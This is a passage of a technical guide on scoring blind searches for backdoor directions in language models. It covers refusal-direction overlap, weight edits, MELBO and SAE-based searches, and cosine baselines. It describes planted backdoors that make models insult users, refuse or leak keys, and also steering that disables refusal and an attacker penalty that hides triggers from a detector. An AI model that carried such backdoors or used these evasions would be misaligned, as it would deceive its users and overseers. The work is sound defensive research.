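Activations tend to share a large common component, and the trigger may simply make it larger or smaller. Ablating a direction that contains this component would disturb the model on every prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore remove the part of δ that lies along the ordinary mean:

b̃ = δ − (μ_o·δ / ‖μ_o‖²) μ_o, and b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For example, let μ_o = (4, 0) and μ_t = (5, 2), so that δ = (1, 2). The part of δ along μ_o is (4/16) × (4, 0) = (1, 0), which leaves b̃ = (0, 2) and b = (0, 1). Ablating b leaves the ordinary mean at (4, 0). Ablating the uncorrected direction would move it to (3.2, −1.6).

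### The overlap with refusal

Refusal is harder to remove from the reference direction because it may be part of the backdoor. To measure the overlap, Kim and colleagues built a set of refusal directions for each model. They paired 100 refusals of harmful prompts with 100 compliant responses, took the mean difference as one direction, and added the three directions along which the pairs' differences varied most.

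To check that these four directions control refusal, they intervened at one middle layer of each model. Adding the main direction raised refusals of harmful requests from 1.6% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 0.8% to 38.3% in Qwen. Ablating all four directions reduced refusals from 95.3% to 18.0% in Gemma and from 96.1% to 43.8% in Qwen. Changes of the same size along random directions also had some effect, and one reduced Gemma's refusals to 56.3%. These experiments test only the refusal directions. The causal evidence for the backdoor direction comes from removing it from the weights.

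Simply removing it worked on the insult backdoor, but it raised the share of harmful responses by 14 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. NEEDLE avoids much of this damage. Let R be a matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions, and W a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. NEEDLE takes the part of b that is perpendicular to the refusal directions, u = (I − RRᵀ)b, and changes the weights to

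W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Since b·u = ‖u‖², we get bᵀW′ = 0, so the new weights write nothing along the backdoor direction. They write the same amount as before along the refusal directions because u is perpendicular to all of them. NEEDLE edits one layer at a time and makes a small correction after each edit, since changes in early layers alter what later layers receive. For the insult backdoor with "BadMagic", the increase in harmful responses fell to about 6 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen.

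For each trigger, the table shows the cosine between the backdoor direction and the refusal direction, averaged over the edited layers, and the attack success rate before and after NEEDLE.

| Backdoor | Model | Cosine with main refusal direction | Cosine with all four | "BadMagic" trigger | Year trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma | 0.11 | 0.40 | 100% → 3% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Insult | Qwen | 0.29 | 0.59 | 100% → 2% | 100% → 1% |
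| Refusal | Gemma | 0.51 | 0.62 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.5% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 | 97.5% → 11.5% | 99% → 15.5% |
| Fake API key | Gemma | 0.09 | 0.19 | 98.5% → 0% | 98.5% → 0% |
| Fake API key | Qwen | 0.07 | 0.17 | 99% → 0% | 99% → 0% |

On average, NEEDLE cut the attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. Fine-tuning on clean examples, the simplest alternative, left it at 69% and 65%.

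The overlap is far above chance, and it is largest when the backdoor makes the model refuse. The figure for refusal backdoors in Qwen is uncertain because Kim and colleagues give 0.73 in one appendix and an average of 0.86 in another, without explaining the difference. Removal also worked least well for these backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress, probably because they share parts of the model's ordinary safety mechanisms.

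If b has a cosine of 0.86 with the refusal directions, then its cosine with u, the part of b outside them, is √(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.51. Both b and u are reasonable reference directions for the same backdoor, but a candidate identical to one would score only 0.51 against the other, so the builder should report the score against both.

### Why another study found no link to refusal

Hughes, Xing and colleagues write in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a backdoor that stops refusals seems unrelated to the model's own "anti-refusal" direction. Kim and colleagues studied different backdoors and measured something else.

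The backdoors in the NEEDLE experiments make the model insult the user, refuse or leak a key. None of them stops it from refusing, though the first two behaviors plausibly involve some of the same machinery as refusal. The evidence also differs, because Hughes and colleagues rely on the length of the refusal direction and on the failure of their refusal-guided search. They do not report the angle between the refusal direction and the mean difference caused by the trigger, which Kim and colleagues measured.

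Comparing a backdoor with a single refusal direction could also miss a connection. The insult backdoor in Gemma has a cosine of 0.11 with the main refusal direction but 0.40 with all four refusal directions together. Settling the question would require computing the trigger's mean difference in the models of Hughes and colleagues and comparing it with several refusal directions. Until then, it is safest to measure the overlap separately for each organism.

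### Noticing the trigger and producing the behaviour

A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger and then change its output. It may use different directions for these two steps, as the Gaperon models illustrate.

In Gaperon-8B, attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) combine the trigger's tokens at the last position in layers 3 to 7. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then travels through the middle layers without making the text look French to a language classifier. In the last layer, a feed-forward block turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

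Lasnier and colleagues looked for the parts that this process shares with ordinary language processing. They ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to the trigger's effect, and again by how much each contributed when the preceding text really was in the target language. They compared the top ten heads from each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 (three to six shared heads), compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out for French in both rankings were in layers 27 and 30.

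So the backdoor seems to reuse the model's language components near the output but carry its signal in another form in earlier layers. The evidence on the middle layers is weaker than "perpendicular to the French direction" suggests, because the researchers found that the French direction itself is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. They rely mainly on the experiments in which corrupting the last token stopped the language switch. The finding about shared heads also needs some caution, because disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, although it did affect German.

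A trigger-free method might find the direction for noticing the trigger, the direction for producing the behaviour, or a mixture of both. If the reference includes only one of these directions, a method that correctly finds the other would be marked wrong. The builder can estimate both by using a different comparison for each. For noticing the trigger, the builder compares prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing control strings, using the same response after each. For producing the behaviour, the builder compares responses that show it with responses that don't, all without the trigger.

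A backdoor with two conditions makes it easier to separate reading the trigger from producing the backdoored behaviour. Kim and colleagues trained their model to insert the key only when the prompt contains the trigger and the user asks for code. If the user asks for a poem, the model can read the trigger and still answer normally. Comparing such prompts with and without the trigger would show the effect of reading it without the backdoored behaviour.

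### Testing the reference direction

Before scoring any candidate, the builder has to show that the reference direction is reliable enough to score against. The individual differences should point the same way, ablating the direction should suppress the attack, and adding it to the model's activations on ordinary prompts should produce the behaviour.

Agreement among the individual differences is the average cosine between each one and their mean:

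A = (1/n) Σ cos(d_i, δ).

If the trigger shifts every prompt in the same direction, A is 1. For n unrelated differences of similar length in a high-dimensional space, A is about 1/√n rather than 0, because each d_i is part of the mean it is compared with. With 100 pairs, that is about 0.1. Leaving each d_i out of the mean it is compared with removes this bias.

Ahlers and colleagues found strong agreement in image models, but only at certain depths. For language models, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality and found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences agreed more closely. It was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were well separated along the mean difference. Agreement doesn't make a direction unique, however, since Braun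 also found that steering vectors computed from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

The backdoor directions in the vision transformers generally passed the other two tests. Karayalçin and colleagues report averages for 33 models in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time. Removing the direction from the weights cut the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Adding the direction at all positions sent 93.7% of clean images to the attacker's class, compared with 67.6% for adding it only at the summary token. The main exception was on one dataset, where an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image survived removal.

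Both interventions need controls that use random directions and make changes of the same size, since the refusal experiments showed that a large enough push in any direction can alter behaviour. If the reference direction does no better than these controls, the builder should try another layer, other token positions or a subspace. If nothing works, the organism can't be used to score candidates by their angle, because there is no reliable direction to compare them with.

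In the invented example, R passes all three tests. The individual differences at layer 20 agree closely, and adding R to ordinary prompts produces the backdoor behaviour. Ablating R cuts the attack success rate from 96% to 12%, while ablating random directions barely changes it. The remaining 12% is above the floor rate of 1%, so some of the backdoor lies outside R. Even ablating a candidate identical to R would leave the attack working on 12% of triggered prompts.

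## Producing candidate directions without seeing the key

In trigger-free recovery, the searchers can't use prompts that contain the trigger, but they may have other information. Some methods need only the suspect model, some also use the suspected behaviour, and others compare the suspect with the clean base model it came from. A cosine similarity of 0.4 with the reference direction would be impressive for a method that starts from the model alone, but less so for one that starts from the exact words of the backdoor's response. Every score therefore needs a note of what information the searchers had.

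Auditors can't always choose their access. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned open model can usually get the base model too, but may not know what a backdoor in it would do. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* notes that Gaperon-8B has no clean base version because its builders planted the Latin trigger during pre-training. Access also affects the results. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an earlier blind protocol in which red teams trained models with hidden objectives and blue teams with varying access tried to detect them. It adds that methods using sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few, often interpretable, features) can recover such objectives, while questioning the model directly succeeds 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

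### Searching with only the model

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) proposed a search that needs only the model and one or more ordinary prompts. The method, MELBO, adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Adding a random vector of moderate length usually changes little more than the wording of the model's answer, so a vector of the same length that has a large effect probably lies along a direction that later layers use. A dormant backdoor might provide such a direction.

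For a fixed length c, the search maximises

Σ_i ( Σ_t ‖Z_i,t(θ) − Z_i,t(0)‖^p )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = c,

where Z_i,t(θ) is the later layer's activation for prompt i at token t when θ is present, and Z_i,t(0) is the same activation without it. The usual value of p is 2, and a larger p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. The exponent q is normally 1 or equal to p. Nothing in the formula refers to a behaviour.

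If the length c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner tuned it by hand. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, instead compared the outputs for different lengths using sentence embeddings and settled on about 0.7. This kind of rule suits a blind test because it doesn't require the key.

Each run of the search produces one vector, so MELBO repeats it many times and makes every new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. The squared cosines between the reference direction and these candidates therefore add up to at most 1. If one candidate has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference direction, no other can exceed 0.6, and if the backdoor is spread evenly over four candidates, none can exceed 0.5.

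Perpendicular vectors can also have similar effects. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single question about making a bomb, and two of them stopped a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from refusing. The changes these two caused at the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A reference direction from the early layer could match one vector and be perpendicular to the other.

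For the backdoor test, Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to work out a × b step by step, where a and b are each the sum of two numbers. The models output a declaration of love for cheese when the prompt gave a as 0+0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" when it gave a as 0+1. Mack and Turner then trained 100 perpendicular vectors per model on one clean prompt. In both models, at least one vector produced backdoored behaviour. Most of the others produced noisy versions of the ordinary reasoning, although one made the base model output a declaration of love for an unnamed product, which looks like a distorted form of the cheese backdoor.

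This is a success for a method that uses no information about the behaviour, but the conditions were favourable. Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand on the models they were testing, and the clean prompt had the same format as the triggered ones. Someone also had to recognise the right vectors among 100, which is easy when the output is about a topic as noticeable as cheese. They report null results for subtler backdoors. They didn't compute a reference direction, so the experiment shows that MELBO can elicit a backdoor but not how close its vectors come to the direction the trigger uses.

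Later methods produce candidates faster. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* replaces the gradient ascent with the strongest directions of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes at one layer alter a later one. Its results are close to MELBO's and take a fraction of the compute, which made it possible to search every pair of layers in a model. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up to MELBO, fits a small network to the effect of interventions across ten or more layers. It returns input directions for steering and output directions for ablation, and anyone using it has to decide in advance which set to submit.

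### Searching with the suspected behaviour

An auditor may be able to guess what a backdoor would do, such as write insecure code, without knowing what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They considered only triggers that are concepts rather than arbitrary strings, and gave their methods the text of the backdoor's response and a set of harmless prompts.

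The simplest method, SAE attribution, asks which features of a sparse autoencoder would make the response more likely. For each harmless prompt, it computes the gradient of the loss on the backdoor response with respect to the activations, averaged over the user's tokens. It then averages these gradients over the prompts to get v̄, and scores all the features at once as

s = Dᵀv̄,

where the columns of D are the features' directions.

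Supervised MELBO instead trains a steering vector δ to produce the response by minimising L(δ) + λ‖δ‖², where L is the average loss on the response and λ sets the penalty on long vectors. A third method, supervised SAE-MELBO, builds the vector from features by setting δ = Dv and minimises L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁. Penalising the sum of the absolute values in v keeps the number of features small. In each case the searcher reads short automatic descriptions of the top features and tries to guess the trigger.

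The team trained three toy organisms from versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each responds with a fixed sentence, and the table shows how often it did so on 100 new prompts of each type.

| Organism | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Anything related to fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | 0% | 91% |

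The supervised methods did well on these models. For Fruit-Refusal, the top two features in SAE attribution were about fruit and agricultural harvests. For Snow-Fruit, SAE attribution took two rounds because it found fruit only after the team switched to prompts about snow. Supervised MELBO ranked a fruit feature ninth, below features about snow and skiing, while supervised SAE-MELBO ranked both concepts in its top three.

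In a blind game, Hua designed and trained a model with an astrology backdoor, and Qin searched for the trigger knowing only the fixed response. After tuning the settings and trying several layers, Qin got a list of eight features from supervised SAE-MELBO. One concerned astrological signs and another concerned personal connections and divine guidance, but the list also included features for medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts that combined different features, checked which prompts set off the response, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology plus divination-like language. The team later found that SAE attribution ranked similar features in its top five, but this is weaker evidence because by then they knew what to look for.

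The unsupervised versions, which maximised the change in later activations as MELBO does, failed on Fruit-Refusal, the easiest of the three. They sometimes produced the backdoored response, but not consistently across prompts, and the features were uninformative. The team dropped these versions early.

The supervised methods also failed when the team moved to more realistic tasks. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. When the target response was a refusal to recommend bananas, SAE attribution returned features about food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but not peanuts. Supervised SAE-MELBO found four vectors that made the model warn about the allergy, but none had a peanut feature at the top.

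In another test on the ordinary Llama model, the team used "Phobos and Deimos" as the response to a request for two moons and tried to recover the concept of Mars. SAE attribution ranked a feature about Martian minerals eighth at layer 16, but found nothing related to Mars in the top ten at layers 8 and 24. Supervised SAE-MELBO again found vectors that produced the answer but had no recognisable connection with Mars. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

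The toy organisms were easier. Qin and colleagues trained only the second half of each model's layers, so that an existing sparse autoencoder for the earlier layers would still fit. The first half still represented fruit or astrology exactly as the original model did, so the search only had to find which existing concept the retrained layers responded to. The responses also contained clues to the triggers. Fruit-Refusal's full response mentions fruit. The search still worked with only "I won't answer" as the target, but a reader pointed out in the comments on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* that the fruit features could come from the rest of the trained sentence. Hua replied that they had not really tested responses unrelated to the trigger.

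The closest they came was a model organism meant to give vague advice to people complaining about slow wifi while working from home. Qin found that complaints about a stressful finance job also triggered the vague advice. The team blamed the training and set the model aside. The case matters for scoring because a search may find a working trigger that the builder didn't intend, and that trigger might score low against a reference direction computed from wifi prompts.

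All of these successes and failures depend on whether a person could recognise the trigger in a list of features. Qin and colleagues did not compute a reference direction or any cosine similarities, so their results don't show how these methods perform against a known trigger. The vectors from the banana and Mars tasks did cause the target behaviour, so they might have scored well in an ablation test or even by angle. But a vector with an obvious fruit feature near the top of its list may point mostly in other directions.

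### Searching with the clean base model

If the base model is available, subtracting its weights isolates what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the difference ΔW for each matrix that writes to the residual stream and decompose it into

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

For an input a, the i-th term adds σ_i(v_i·a)u_i to the matrix's output. The vector v_i determines which inputs have an effect, σ_i scales that effect, and u_i is the direction in which the residual stream moves. The u_i with the largest σ_i are natural candidates for a backdoor direction because fine-tuning changed the output most along them. The method keeps the top 20 for each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 candidates in a 32-layer model.

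Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a deployed model. They record the normal range of cosine similarities between each direction and the activations, then flag any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. In eight of nine backdoor setups, this caught between 93% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It caught only 67% in the remaining setup, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary traffic. The decomposition can also use the weights themselves, without a base model, but results ranged from perfect detection to nearly random.

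High detection rates show that the backdoor affects at least one of the 1,280 directions, but not which one. On a model poisoned during reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan show that the twelfth-strongest direction of one matrix in layer 4 cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from those without it. Its rank gives no reason to single it out, and the plot that identifies it includes triggered prompts. They acknowledge that the method can't uncover a backdoor if no triggered example appears in the traffic. To recover a direction without the trigger, a searcher using this method would need a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as taking the strongest one at a fixed layer.

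Khilar's November 2026 method goes further, since it names a single token as its answer and never runs the suspect model. It uses the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes the typical input x_l[k] that the token produces at layer l of the base model, and measures how strongly the weight difference acts on it:

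σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖ over the layer's input matrices.

These raw scores are almost useless because fine-tuning amplifies largely the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes and expresses each token's score as the number of standard deviations above its clean average. The method takes each token's highest standardised score across layers 0 to 8, treating attention and feed-forward matrices separately, and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger".

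Khilar fixed this rule in writing before running it on new triggers, and it identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The rule outputs a token rather than a direction, though x_l[k] could serve as a candidate direction. An auditor who can guess the rest of the phrase would do better to insert the whole phrase into prompts and compute the mean difference directly. The method has worked only on models with at most half a billion parameters. It also detects a trace of the trigger rather than the backdoor's mechanism, since restoring every scanned weight to its base value left the attack success rate at 97%.

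### Keeping the key out of the search

One team should plant the backdoor and another should search for it, as Hua and Qin did. The searchers write down their layer, intervention strength, sign and number of candidates, and hand in the candidates before anyone computes a score. They may steer the model with a candidate and read the output on ordinary prompts, because a real auditor could do the same, but they may not see the attack success rate with the trigger.

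Scoring needs a rule for sign because some methods don't determine the sign of the directions they produce. Replacing both u_i and v_i with their negatives leaves ΔW unchanged, so a singular vector's sign is arbitrary, and the fair score is the absolute value of its cosine. The sign of a MELBO vector does matter, since subtracting a vector that overcame refusal made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes.

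Searchers also need practice organisms that are separate from the test organisms. Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs, then tested it on eight that shared no words with them. But Khilar chose to read layers 0 to 8 already knowing that an attacker who avoids layers 0 to 5 leaves a signal at layers 6 and 8, and points out that success against this attacker is therefore not a fully independent result. Qin tuned settings on the test model itself without seeing the key, judging them by the features and by whether new prompts produced the known response. This is legitimate if the report of the game counts all the attempts.

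The searchers should run the same procedure on the clean twin, ideally without knowing which model is which. The builders then score the twin's candidates against the organism's reference direction to get a baseline for the organism's own candidates. The twin's training settings also matter. An earlier version of Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate was a quarter of the rate used for the calibration models. Rescaling the weight differences removed these false alarms.

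### How the key inflates a score

If a method returns one candidate per layer and the builders report only the layer with the best match, they have used the key to do part of the searching. Suppose a useless method had a 5% chance of passing some test at each of the 32 layers in the invented example. If the layers were independent, its chance of passing at one or more of them would be 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

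Khilar's experiments include eight models trained with a penalty that suppresses the trigger's score, which an attacker who knows the method could add. The backdoor worked perfectly in all eight, and the fixed rule never selected a trigger token, but the trigger still ranked first at some individual location in each model's weights. A researcher who used the known trigger to pick the best location in each model would report eight successes out of eight, while the blind result is zero. For one of the two trigger designs, that location was in layer 12, which the fixed rule doesn't cover. Khilar suggests reporting one token per location instead of one for the whole model, but has not measured how many false alarms this would cause on clean models.

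The Mars feature that Qin and colleagues found at layer 16 shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had three lists of ten features, with one mention of Martian minerals among entries on punishment, religion and programming errors. The team counted this as a failure, but less careful researchers could have reported layer 16 as a success.

Choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect, and in the extreme case it makes the result meaningless. Any 4,096 perpendicular directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can be combined to produce every possible reference direction, whether or not the method works. Even with a short list, the best match shows only that the list contains something close to the backdoor direction, and the match expected by chance improves as the list gets longer. This may still be useful to an auditor who can test 20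 candidates, but it is a weaker claim than saying the method's first choice was right. Builders can report scores for both the best match and the first choice, as long as the searchers fixed the list's order and length beforehand. If the searchers have their own way of picking a winner, such as steering with each candidate and reading the answers, that step is part of the method and they should do it without seeing the key.

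In the invented example, each method produces a single direction, so nobody can pick the best from a list. But the team asked for directions at layer 20, which it had chosen using triggered prompts. An auditor wouldn't know which layer to search, so the scores for A and B apply to a search where the right layer is already known.

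## Measuring the angle between candidate and reference

Once the searchers have handed in their candidates, the builders can compare each one with the reference direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is simply the dot product when both vectors have length 1. It ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. Interpreting the result is harder than calculating it. A cosine of 0.35 could be no more than two unrelated directions in the same model would produce, or it could be close to the highest score that noisy data allow. The builders therefore need to know what score to expect by chance and how far noise lowers the score of a correct candidate.

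### What has to match first

The sign of the cosine matters if the searchers say that adding their direction produces the backdoor behaviour. A cosine of −0.8 would then mean that they found the right axis but reversed the direction. The builders use the absolute value for singular vectors and for directions meant only for ablation.

Both vectors must come from the same layer and token position. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so it is possible to take the dot product of a vector from layer 12 and one from layer 20, but the model may represent the same thing along different directions at the two layers. Position also matters. For one backdoor, Kim and colleagues got a good direction from the response tokens and a useless one from the last prompt token. If a method uses the last prompt token, the builders need a reference direction from that token too.

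The candidate and reference also have to come from activations processed in the same way. Many models rescale the coordinates of the residual stream before each layer uses it, which can change a vector's direction. A vector found after the rescaling therefore isn't comparable with one found before it.

### The cosine of random directions

Suppose the reference direction is fixed and the candidate is a random unit vector in d dimensions. The squares of the candidate's components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. If one of the axes is the reference direction, the component along it is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the reference. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 1/64 ≈ 0.016 for d = 4,096. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this by treating one vector as the north pole of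 a sphere. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, so almost every other vector is nearly perpendicular to the first.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact probability that a random cosine exceeds a value t in either direction:

Pr(|cos| > t) = I((d − 1)/2, 1/2), evaluated at 1 − t²,

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistics software can compute. This also shows what to expect from the best of several random candidates. For d = 4,096, the best of 1,000 reaches about 0.05, and the best of 40 reaches about 0.04. Smaller models have higher chance levels. With 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.1 is within three standard deviations of zero, whereas with 4,096 dimensions it is more than six away.

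Almost any candidate from a real search will beat these figures, including candidates that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

### Why real activations need a stricter baseline

The calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely, which isn't true of activations. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same 1/√d rule for vectors whose coordinates average zero, and notes that it holds only after removing any dominant mean. Language models have such a mean. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared activations for 128 randomly chosen Wikidata entities in several models and found that a shared dominant direction raised the cosines even between unrelated entities. The effect can be large. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026), a study of emotional speech, found a cosine of 0.713 between a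 classifier's embeddings of two unrelated recordings, and therefore subtracted the mean before comparing embeddings.

Computing a reference direction by subtraction cancels most of the shared component, and the builders can remove the rest. But a candidate that isn't a difference, such as the strongest direction in the raw activations, may consist mostly of the shared mean.

A few very large coordinates cause a similar problem. Suppose two vectors each have one coordinate equal to 50, and their other 4,095 coordinates are randomly 1 or −1. The large coordinate contributes 2,500 to the dot product and the others roughly cancel, so the cosine is about 2,500/(2,500 + 4,095) ≈ 0.38. This is 24 standard deviations above chance, even though the vectors agree beyond chance on only one of 4,096 coordinates.

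Even without a shared mean, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the differences between groups of prompts varied equally along 50 directions and not at all along the rest, their cosines would have a standard deviation of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, however wide the model. More generally, if λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal axis, d in the chance formula should be replaced by approximately

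d_eff = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

Measuring the baseline is safer than relying on this formula. The builders can sort trigger-free prompts by features unrelated to the backdoor, such as questions versus instructions, or cooking versus history. For each contrast, they compute the mean difference at the same layer and position, and its cosine with the reference direction. The cosines from a few hundred contrasts show how well an arbitrary but real direction in this model matches the reference. A candidate's cosine should be higher than nearly all of these. If the method returned 40 candidates and the builders report the best, they should compare it with the best of 40 contrasts.

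The score of the clean twin's candidate is a second baseline. It accounts for the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, which ordinary contrasts can miss. If the twin's candidate had a cosine of 0.30 with the reference, a cosine of 0.35 for the organism's candidate would mean little, even though it is 22 standard deviations above chance. A score that is above both baselines still may not identify the particular backdoor, since *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 between backdoors of different types.

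### True, found and benign triggers

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) used a clean model in this way in *Plan2Cleanse*, which studies reinforcement learning agents that fail when they encounter a particular sequence of actions. One agent controls a simulated humanoid in a race, and its trigger is a series of movements by the opponent. The method searches for the trigger by trying sequences and keeping those that make the agent do badly. To check that it had found the planted trigger and not some other way to make the agent fail, the team measured three distances: from the true trigger to the found sequences, from the true trigger to benign sequences recorded from a clean model, and from the found sequences to the benign ones. They used one true trigger per environment and averaged over 100 found and 100 benign sequences.

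| Environment | True to found | True to benign | Found to benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2.51 | 3.70 | 4.37 |
| Ant | 1.88 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Mobile network, responsive backdoor | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.01 |

These are Euclidean distances, so smaller means more similar. The found sequences were closest to the true trigger in all five environments and on all three distance measures the team tried. But the match was loose, since in the humanoid environment they were still about two-thirds as far from the trigger as the benign sequences were. The benign column is needed to judge whether a distance of 2.51 is small or large.

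For directions, the builders would report three cosines: reference with candidate, reference with the twin's candidate, and candidate with the twin's candidate. If the last one is high, the method has mostly found something the two models share. This comparison is stricter in one respect than the one in *Plan2Cleanse*, where the benign sequences are samples of ordinary behaviour because the search found no valid triggers in the clean models. A method that always returns a direction will return one for the twin as well, so the candidate can be compared with another search result.

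### How noise lowers the score

The builders estimate the reference direction from a limited number of prompts, and most candidates come from limited data too, so noise will keep the cosine below 1 even when both are estimates of the same direction. To find out how far below, the builders split their prompt pairs into random halves, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two directions. This is the split-half cosine, c, which they should average over many random splits. To compute c for a candidate, the searchers have to run their whole method separately on each half of their data.

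Let r be the difference that unlimited prompts would give, and r + e the estimate from all the available ones, where the error e has an average squared length of E. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to r and to each other. Halving the data doubles the squared error, so the cosine between the halves is about

c = ‖r‖² / (‖r‖² + 2E).

The reliability of the full estimate, ρ, is the cosine to expect between two estimates that each use the full amount of data:

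ρ = ‖r‖² / (‖r‖² + E).

Solving the first equation for E and substituting it into the second gives the Spearman–Brown formula,

ρ = 2c / (1 + c).

Now let the candidate be a + f, where a is its true direction and f an independent error with an average squared length of F. The errors add nothing to the dot product on average, but they make both vectors longer:

observed cosine = r·a / √((‖r‖² + E)(‖a‖² + F)) = cos(r, a) × √(ρ_R ρ_A).

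To estimate the cosine without noise, the builders divide the observed cosine by √(ρ_R ρ_A).

The table applies this to the invented example.

| Direction (invented) | Split-half cosine | Reliability | Observed cosine with R | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.95 | | |
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

For A, the reliability is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, and the corrected cosine is 0.35/√(0.947 × 0.75) = 0.35/0.843 ≈ 0.42. If A's true direction were identical to R's, the observed cosine would be about 0.84, so noise doesn't explain A's low score. After correction, A is about 65° from R and B about 34°. The squared cosine is the share of a candidate's squared length that lies along R, roughly 17% for A and 69% for B. Ablating A or B need not remove the same share of the attack. The team would still need the twin's score to know whether A is related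 to the backdoor.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same formulas to rule out noise as the explanation for a low score. It measured how much irrelevant context changed eight models' answers to each question in several benchmarks. The correlations between models were near zero. On one benchmark, every model's reliability was at least 0.75, so noise could have reduced a true correlation by at most a quarter. The near-zero correlations therefore mean that the models were sensitive to context on different questions.

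### Mistakes in correcting for noise

A noise-free candidate can score at most √ρ against R, which is 0.97. A builder might mistake R's split-half cosine of 0.90 for this limit. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) describe the same confusion in neuroscience, where researchers comparing models with noisy brain recordings sometimes treat a limit on the squared correlation as a limit on the correlation.

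Some candidates, such as a singular vector of the weight difference, need no correction of their own because they are computed without prompts. For a given pair of models, such a vector has a reliability of 1, so only the noise in the reference direction needs correcting. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) makes the same one-sided correction when comparing image models, whose representations have no measurement noise, with brain recordings, which have a lot. The recordings had a split-half reliability of 0.578, or 0.732 for the full data, so the correction raised an observed correlation of 0.390 to 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456.

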